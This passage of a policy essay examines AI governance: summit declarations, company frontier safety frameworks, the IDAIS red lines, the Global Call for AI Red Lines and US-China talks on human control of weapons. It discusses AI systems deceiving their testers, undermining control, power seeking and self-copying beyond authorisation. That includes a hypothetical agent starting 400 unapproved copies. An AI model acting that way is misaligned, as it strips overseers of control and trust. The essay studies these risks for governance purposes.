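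Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, although it offers even less practical clarity than the Paris one and does little more on security than recognise its importance. This casts some doubt on Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris. The British government may have expected less from a summit about development. It may also have wanted to avoid breaking with a new American administration in Paris, a motive it was unlikely to state publicly.

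ÓhÉigeartaigh thought that a summit covering extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion together would produce a watered-down text, and the New Delhi declaration fits that prediction well. He recommended separate talks about the security of the most advanced models. Such talks should be easier for the United States to accept, because they wouldn't require heavy regulation across society. They might also have met the British complaint about national security. But they would leave out most of the subjects that draw developing countries to take part.

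### What companies promised in Seoul

The summit text that came closest to concrete rules was the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which no government signed. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted it at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them and give examples. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

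This promise has named parties, a deadline and a consequence, which the governments' declarations mostly lack. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with "input" from their home governments "as appropriate". The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes reactions to the commitments. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, still welcomed them as an agreement to set out red lines. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI centre in China, added that different companies' thresholds needed to be "interoperable".

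MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined by February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

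By December 2025, nineteen months after the Seoul summit and ten months after the deadline, fewer than half of the twenty companies had kept the central promise, because only nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

It is also hard to hold companies to many of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found some commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

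The companies agree most closely about biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that companies use slight variations on one core threshold, whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological threats. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

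The differences are larger for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of three leading companies. One OpenAI threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is likely to cause. Anthropic postponed setting a threshold in one version of its policy and dropped the category in the next, in February 2026, leaving it without one. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

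Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes. They then subtract the figure for a world without AI. In an invented example where each success causes $1 million in harm, if AI raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,200 and the success rate from 5% to 6%, expected harm would rise by $22 million, from $50 million to $72 million.

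An auditor could use this method to compare companies that worry about cyberattacks for different reasons, but the method needs data. The calculation uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to justify any number. The US Sentencing Commission also lacked enough data when it tried to base sentences on deterrence.

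Ministers in Seoul planned shared thresholds, but the Paris and New Delhi texts do not include them. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were still working out how to derive a common minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had expanded their frameworks, but that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

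Companies can also rewrite their own rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company explains them publicly. Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date, which is difficult with a treaty. But a threshold is a weak red line if the company can move it whenever it likes.

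### How Chinese companies' promises compare

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments, which a think tank under China's industry ministry had announced. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what they can and cannot do. The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source releases.

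The Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company will do if a model reaches one, but the Chinese text does not. This difference is large because a company can keep a promise to test its models whatever the tests reveal. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI.

None of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But five companies from other countries had not published one either. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which had not joined the commitments, published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

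### The military declaration in Spain

Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that the Paris Statement, like the earlier summit texts, covers only civil uses of AI. Governments discuss military uses at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Governments would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". This is mostly mid-level agreement, which applies to one field but doesn't specify how much responsibility or testing is enough.

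Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Pakistan, but not the United States or China. More than 50 countries had endorsed the first summit's document, and more than 60 the second's. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the A Coruña declaration was the first that neither the United States nor China supported.

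Some countries hesitated for reasons unrelated to weapons. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of joint agreements. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government rejects the rule. Nine months later, American and Chinese leaders both endorsed human control in their own words.

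### Geneva and Shanghai in the summer of 2026

The UN dialogue that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact, and again in Paris, opened in Geneva in July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister who spoke for about forty countries, wanted AI to be firmly based on human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. These concerns differ considerably from the weapons and runaway systems that ministers had discussed in Seoul. Nearly every reason for limiting AI will be represented in a forum of nearly every country, so participants are less likely to share a theory, which makes agreement on particular rules more valuable.

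Xi gave his Shanghai speech the same month. At the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Concordia AI launched a new version of a platform that monitors risks from advanced models. According to its newsletter, AI Safety in China, Concordia reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Governments had still not agreed on a threshold, but an independent group could apply its own to many companies' models.

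The title of a Brookings briefing on that season's meetings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), gives a gloomier view of them. The next summit in the main series will be in Geneva in June 2027. Switzerland wants it to link standard-setting more closely with science and practical use.

### Whether vague declarations help

Critics can argue that vague declarations hide disagreement and use up political will that governments could have put into real rules. The New Delhi text supports the first complaint, since the United States and China could both sign it without settling their disagreements. Stix and Maas had warned of this danger. The second complaint is harder to test because nobody can observe the agreement governments might otherwise have reached, but there are some signs of fatigue. RSIS doubts that another military summit will take place and thinks any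 future one will have to do more than produce a document.

Defenders of the summits can point to lasting results. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, Britain used Bletchley to launch the first AI Safety Institute and commission a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That project continues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives governments a common term, "if-then commitments", for company rules that require a set response once a model reaches a threshold. Lawmakers have also made parts of the Seoul promise more binding. California now requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk.

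*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces work on AI red lines to the Seoul texts, but such company policies predate the summits. METR proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, before the Bletchley summit. The summits spread the idea to more companies and gave them a deadline.

On balance, the record supports the defenders, but only for a small part of what governments signed or announced. The most useful results came when a specific group or company was responsible for a task. Bengio's group had to write a report, and named companies had to publish frameworks. The plan for shared thresholds had a target date, but 27 governments and the EU were jointly responsible for it, and no common thresholds followed. The general principles are even harder to link to later events.

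A signature shows that a government was willing to endorse a declaration publicly when it signed, but not whether it will make sacrifices to honour it. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused to sign in Paris after a change of president, and signed again in New Delhi. Eight of the companies that joined the Seoul commitments had not published a proper safety framework by the end of 2025, while Shanghai AI Lab published one without joining.

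Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it relied on the company's own answers to a survey. It could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. It would be much better evidence if a company reached one of its own thresholds and held back a model while a competitor released one.

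## Red lines written by scientists from rival countries

Two months before the ministers met in Seoul, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a track-two dialogue about extreme risks from AI. They listed five things that AI systems should never do or be able to do. This went further than the ministers, who named dangerous capabilities but didn't forbid any.

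### The dialogues from 2023 to 2026

Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They held the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the meeting's statement with nineteen signatories. The signatories recommended "clear red lines" and wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but they didn't name a line. They wrote in English that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades, and in Chinese that it will.

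The list came from the second meeting, in March 2024. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). *AI Safety in China #13* reports 24 signatories, including British government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed.

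The Beijing signatories had promised to add to their list at later meetings, but when they met in Venice that September, they worked instead on how to enforce it, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing until its model passed a threshold, and would then have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design was safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the case before training continued. The signatories wanted new funds for verification research, so that states could eventually check one another's claims.

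The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards. Afterwards they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

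The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford research centre hosted the latest meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the meeting's statement in Chinese and English. The statement is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The scientists expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The statement mentions loss of control, which had been central in Beijing and Shanghai, only in a warning near the end, and it doesn't use the term "red line".

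The change of subject makes diplomatic sense, since misuse is the danger that the American and Chinese governments most clearly share. But the English and Chinese texts define "non-state actors" differently. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote defines them as people acting without a government's authorisation. A criminal gang that a ministry secretly hires to attack a foreign power grid is a non-state actor under the English definition but probably not under the Chinese one. The stakes also differ, from "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Treaty drafters should expect worse discrepancies, since even scientists who like and trust each other missed or accepted these.

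### The five Beijing red lines

The table lists the prohibitions in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The third column gives reasons a government might accept each one, and the last gives a question the wording leaves open.

| Red line | What it rules out | Possible rationales | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building new systems at least as capable | Loss of control; theft or unauthorised use; a regulator's wish to know what is running | Can one approval cover many copies? |
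| Power seeking | Actions by a system that "unduly increase its power and influence" | Loss of control; protection of a ruling party or of democratic institutions | What is undue? |
| Assisting weapon development | Systems that substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Terrorism; nuclear powers' wish to remain few; moral objection to the weapons | Do a government's own weapons laboratories count? |
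| Cyberattacks | Systems that can carry out attacks autonomously, causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Crime; economic stability; fear of accidental war | How much autonomy, and how large a loss? |
| Deception | Systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines | Loss of control; the authority of regulators; customers' trust | How would anyone catch a system that deceives its testers? |

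Each red line has at least two possible rationales, which should help it last if one lapses. But some rationales lead to different readings of the same line. A nuclear power that accepts the line on weapons out of fear of terrorism will assume that its own warhead designers can keep using AI. A country without nuclear weapons might accept the same line hoping that it forbids this. The text uses the word "actors" and makes no exception for governments.

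Some of the lines also forbid an ability rather than an action. A system crosses the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception if it is able to do these things, even if it never does, whereas it crosses the line on power seeking only by acting. Abilities are easier to test for before release, but banning them also rules out useful systems. For example, an AI system that can find and exploit software flaws is valuable to the people who repair them.

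The London statement suggests that AI has already reached, or nearly reached, the cyberattack red line. Its signatories wrote that some advanced systems could now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. One could object that these systems aren't acting autonomously, because a person still has to start the operation. Even so, the scientists' recommendations changed. In 2023 they wanted operators to terminate any system that crossed a red line, but in 2026 they recommended identity checks for users and early access for defenders, measures that assume such systems will stay in use.

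### A hard case about self-copying

Suppose a company uses its own data centre to run an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. In January the operations manager gave the agent written permission to start extra copies of itself whenever customers were waiting. One night in June demand jumps, and the agent starts 400 copies. By the time anyone notices in the morning, the agent has closed most of them.

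The manager gave explicit permission, so the agent arguably had human approval. But the Beijing rule requires approval "and assistance", and nobody assisted, so on a literal reading the agent broke the rule. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a later campaign, offers a similar rule as an example and describes it as a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. This version requires only "explicit human authorization", so the January permission might be enough.

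A government that fears loss of control will probably call this a violation. In its view, the rule exists so that people decide how many such systems are running, and nobody decided to run 400. Because the staff were asleep, they also wouldn't have noticed if the agent had been multiplying for some purpose of its own.

A government that fears unauthorised use will see nothing wrong in this case, because the agent ran on its owner's machines and served its owner's customers, and no copy of it left the building.

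The second government can also object when the first does not. Suppose an engineer at the company quietly sets up one copy for a friend's business. The first government has little reason to object, because a human approved the copy, helped set it up and can switch it off. The second government will call it theft. Being stricter about "approval" would not be enough to settle the matter, because the two governments want approval from different people and for different purposes.

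The rule could be redrafted like this:

*Nobody, whether a person or an AI system, may start a copy of an AI system without written authorisation from its owner. The authorisation must name the data centre, set a maximum number of copies and expire after thirty days. The operator must record every copy, and a person on duty must be able to stop all of them within ten minutes without the system's cooperation.*

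Both governments would now condemn the 400 copies, because the January permission had expired and never included a limit. Both would also condemn the engineer's copy, which the owner hadn't authorised. If the manager had renewed the permission on 1 June with a limit of 500, and someone on the night shift could have stopped the copying, both would allow the 400 copies. The governments still disagree about whether the danger is escape or theft, but they no longer need to settle that to decide these cases.

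The company would be the first to notice the redraft's drawbacks. Online services routinely add capacity automatically when they are busy, and the limit will one day force the company to turn away a customer who needed a harmless 501st copy. Someone would also have to be awake all night. The records would show inspectors how much computing power the company has and where, and Coe and Vaynman found that this sort of exposure makes states refuse inspections.

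Each government also has to accept conditions that it doesn't care about. The one that fears theft has to accept shutdown drills, while the one that fears loss of control has to accept paperwork about ownership. The second government also gives up a protection, because the redraft drops the word "assistance" and so lets a machine start copies without human help. The numbers are arbitrary. Ten minutes may be plenty for a customer service agent but far too long for a system that could send itself elsewhere in seconds.

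The redraft also leaves out the half of the Beijing rule that covers systems that improve themselves. A rule on self-improvement would need a separate text and probably a harder negotiation, since many developers want a system that helps write its successor's training code. The redraft doesn't cover an agent that hands its work to a different company's model either, because that agent never copies anything.

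### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two civil society groups launched a much broader appeal, the Global Call. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage it, and its website lists more than 300 prominent signatories and more than 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Zhipu, under its international name, Z.ai.

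They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Even if fully met, the organisers' own suggested timetable would only have started treaty talks by then, not produced an enforceable agreement. States might endorse some first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define clear, verifiable ones at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers might then open negotiations by the end of the year.

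Governments missed the early steps. The New Delhi declaration didn't mention risk, let alone red lines. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes in Geneva as unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that most groups ranked safety first, while only governments put help with building AI capacity first. This is a serious obstacle for the campaign, because only governments can meet its demand.

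AI was a major subject at the General Assembly in September 2026 and during Xi's visit to Washington (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #82*, 2026). But on 24 November the head of the UN was still asking countries to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). In early December, with less than four weeks left, governments had no international agreement of the kind the signatories wanted. The Shenzhen understanding came closest, but it involved only two countries and had no enforcement.

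### The dispute over what the call left out

The call warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of "meaningful human control", but it doesn't mention extinction. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organisers, said in an online discussion that they hesitated over the word for a long time, but left it out because they thought it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. He argued that losing control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so people could agree to prevent it without agreeing on what would follow. Early signatories had also told the organisers that policymakers found loss of control more concrete.

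This is close to what Sunstein advised. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who expects it to run hospitals badly can both want people to stay in charge. But "meaningful human control" isn't a low-level rule, and they may want very different amounts of it.

The call also named no specific red line. Critics in the discussion said that deciding on the lines was the whole problem, and asked how the call differed from any other request for regulation. They predicted conflict once signatories discovered that they had endorsed quite different things. One complaint was that abilities like self-replication have no natural threshold, because models improve at them gradually. The critics doubted that anyone would stop without an obvious place to do so.

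Segerie replied that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team couldn't agree on wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The organisers therefore put examples on the website and left the exact terms to later negotiations between scientists and diplomats. He also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power choose an acceptable chance of catastrophe, such as one in ten thousand a year, and could as easily have chosen one ten times higher or lower. He cares that there is a number and that something happens when a system passes it. A technical body could revise the number as the science improved.

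He is right that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. But an aviation regulator can estimate risk from decades of crashes and component failures, and nobody has such a record for AI systems that escape control. He also cited a more exact line from OpenAI's safety policy, and people could at least argue about whether a system had crossed it. The line is a system that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

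His reply doesn't answer the critics' main point. Three hundred people agreed that governments should draw lines, but they didn't agree on specific ones. Some of the examples on the website would cause disagreement immediately. One would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", yet according to the same website, leading companies already rate their newest models as a medium to high risk for biological misuse. Some signatories might conclude that those models should be taken off the market, but the company employees who signed presumably would not.

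Segerie's account is also better evidence than the summit declarations for the idea that wider support goes with vaguer wording. Segerie, an organiser, says directly that he and his colleagues left out both the word and the lines to get more signatures.

### Agreement on research, and a list without consensus

Scientists can avoid that problem by agreeing on what to study. In 2025 Singapore brought researchers together to identify safety research that was, in the words of the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), "broadly agreed to be valuable". They built on the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. A second meeting followed in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists contributors from the Chinese company Huawei, Fudan University in Shanghai and Japan's AI Safety Institute, among others.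 Its stated purpose is to attract enough public and private money that safety research can keep up with AI's growing abilities.

A research priority requires very little of people who disagree with it. A scientist who thinks loss of control is far-fetched can leave that work to others, and no company has to hold back a model. This makes it easier for rivals to agree, but their agreement in the Singapore documents can't show whether they would accept a prohibition. The documents may help indirectly, since negotiators can't write a usable threshold until researchers know how to measure the ability in question.

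The Athens Roundtable, which met in London despite its name, tried to get closer to prohibitions. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their proposals into seven areas:

- manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
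- offensive hacking
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The report's specific red lines are ideas that won notable support in group discussions, and it states that they "do not represent full consensus". The report is more honest about this than most such documents, but it does not make clear who supported which red lines or whether anyone objected.

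The Global Call's organisers make a bolder claim. They held six workshops in five countries, including one in Athens, and report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every one. But the workshops weren't independent of each other, because the same campaign organised them all and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI red lines have probably read many of the same papers. The result does suggest that a negotiating agenda would be fairly easy to write. Negotiators would still have a lot to do to turn those areas into rules, as the Beijing line on copying shows.

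### What would make a red line workable

Proposals for red lines usually include standards that a good red line should meet. The Global Call asks for lines that are clear and verifiable. Its organisers want any treaty to include a definite list of prohibitions, checks that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee them. The World Economic Forum (2025) adds that red lines should cover harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves as well as harmful uses by people, but needn't cover everything undesirable. The Beijing signatories would require developers to show that a system won't cross a line, through thorough testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof.

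Some of the Beijing red lines meet these standards better than others. The weapons rule is the clearest, because it refers partly to conventions that governments have already spent decades interpreting. The word "unduly" makes the rule on power seeking nearly impossible to apply. The deception rule is clear enough, but a system that breaks it could pass the tests for all the other rules by fooling the tester. Developers would therefore need evidence from inside the system as well as from its answers.

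Governments that support a red line for different reasons should also check that they would apply it the same way. Before signing, each side could write down a dozen awkward cases and rule on them separately. If their answers match, they probably have a common rule. Any differences will show where to redraft it, as the 400 copies did. This exercise would cost almost nothing, and scientists could do much of it for governments before official talks began.

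### Who signs, and whether governments listen

The organisers of these meetings choose whom to invite, and people who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to come. So the signatures show that some eminent Chinese and Western scientists can agree, but not how common their views are in China or the West. The statements do not bind any government. They may reveal a little about what the Chinese government will tolerate, since Fu Ying and several heads of Chinese institutes would be unlikely to sign a public text if they expected it to get them into trouble.

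The Beijing statement is also weaker evidence for Sunstein's idea than it first appears. Its signatories came from rival countries, but they all justified the rules on the grounds that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks", so they had more or less agreed on the theory. The Global Call's signatories had a much wider range of reasons, but they didn't agree on any particular rule. Neither text shows people with different reasons accepting the same precise red line, which is what governments would have to do.

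Signing the red lines also doesn't show that a signatory will change course. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, but by late 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That might be compatible with the human approval the Beijing text requires, but it is hard to see how it would be compatible with the human assistance the text also requires.

There are some signs that the Beijing statement influenced governments. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about it, but this is weak evidence because officials are usually polite to Turing Award winners. The Seoul ministers' statement, issued two months later, is better evidence. It warned of AI systems that replicate "without explicit human approval", which is strikingly close to Beijing's wording. British officials had signed the Beijing statement, and their government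 co-hosted the Seoul summit. But AI developers had been testing models for autonomous replication since 2023, so both groups could have borrowed from them. China, whose scientists had helped write the Beijing red lines, didn't sign the Seoul statement.

The influence on Chinese institutions is easier to trace. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, grew out of years of work by policy experts that began with a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Several prominent members of China's AI community had joined international meetings and statements on extreme risks. The meetings probably gave these people contacts, arguments and some standing at home, although they were also responding to domestic priorities. Scientists had played a similar part in Cold War arms control. Unofficial talks between the Brookings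 Institution and Tsinghua also preceded the American and Chinese leaders' statements on human control of nuclear weapons.

Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026 may be the most important official text to echo the scientists' concerns. The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, identifies it as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but casts doubt on whether he means what safety researchers mean. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human control, in which people also keep their own judgement and power. On that reading, a perfectly obedient system could still threaten human control if people came to rely on it for their decisions, and none of the five Beijing red lines would forbid such a system.

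## Human control of weapons: one rule from unofficial talks to leaders' statements

The rule that people must stay in control of weapons has gained more support from the American and Chinese governments than any of the scientists' red lines. Experts from the two countries began private talks on AI and national security in 2019. Xi and Joe Biden endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and two years later Bessent announced that Xi and Trump had agreed on something broader. The wording changed at nearly every step, which also changed what the rule might forbid.

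### From private talks to Geneva

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS started their track-two dialogue in October 2019 and have continued it through some bad years between their governments. R. David Edelman, an American participant, explained in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks happen in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", since both countries fear that AI could lead them into a war neither wants. Participants can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". This makes the talks useful but their influence hard to trace, because an official who borrows an idea never has to say where it came from.

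Early on, participants found that without shared definitions they couldn't tell precisely what the other side thought (Brookings, 2025). In August 2024 they published a glossary with two sets of definitions, one written by American experts and the other by Chinese experts (Brookings, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). Reading both helps a negotiator understand what each side means by a term, but someone drafting a treaty would still have to choose between them.

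The two governments' own first talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Ryan Hass, who co-hosts the podcast and once worked on China policy in the White House, called the meeting "shambolic" and said each side had expected a different agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks were about military uses of AI, whereas Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists the technology's risks, global governance and issues of mutual concern as the topics.

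### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings linked this to the track-two dialogue, whose members had already agreed on the same aim. The link is plausible, but the American government didn't need persuading. It had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise, which China did for the first time in Lima.

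China had earlier seemed to have little reason to agree. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (July 2024) argued that keeping AI out of nuclear command was never an attractive bargaining point for Beijing. The United States had already promised to do so without asking for anything in return, so China could not win that promise as a concession.

MacCarthy and Schonander think each government adopted the restraint for "their own, or perhaps similar, reasons", and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. On that reading, Lima is the closest the US-Chinese record comes to the kind of agreement Sunstein described. It also required very little trust, because neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Neither side had much of the temptation to cheat found in a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader who lets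 a machine decide to launch gives up an enormous power and gains mainly speed.

The Lima promise is also narrow, because it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false and didn't report it as an attack. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons, so a government could replace an officer in his role with software and still keep the promise, provided that a person made the final choice, even if that person had only ten minutes and a screen showing incoming missiles. To agree on wording with China, the United States accepted a narrower promise than its own 2022 policy. That policy covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out, so it arguably ruled out such a replacement.

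*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) discussed this wider problem of AI in nuclear command three weeks after the Lima meeting. The problem remained in February 2026, when Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

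### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After such meetings, governments usually publish their own accounts, called readouts, and officials often add remarks that go beyond them. The table compares the American and Chinese versions, starting with the two meetings in 2024.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
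|---|---|---|
| Officials, Geneva, May 2024 | Discussed AI safety; raised misuse of AI, including by China | Discussed risks; objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same principle |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: a protocol on best practices, to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" | An agreement to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments |
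| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents; AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "minimum guardrails"; Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

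In May, Bessent described a purpose for the talks, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who announced only that they would take place. The two governments' accounts differed on other subjects too. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House reported that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements didn't affirm this. An agreement that only one government reports may therefore reflect only that government's impression of the conversation.

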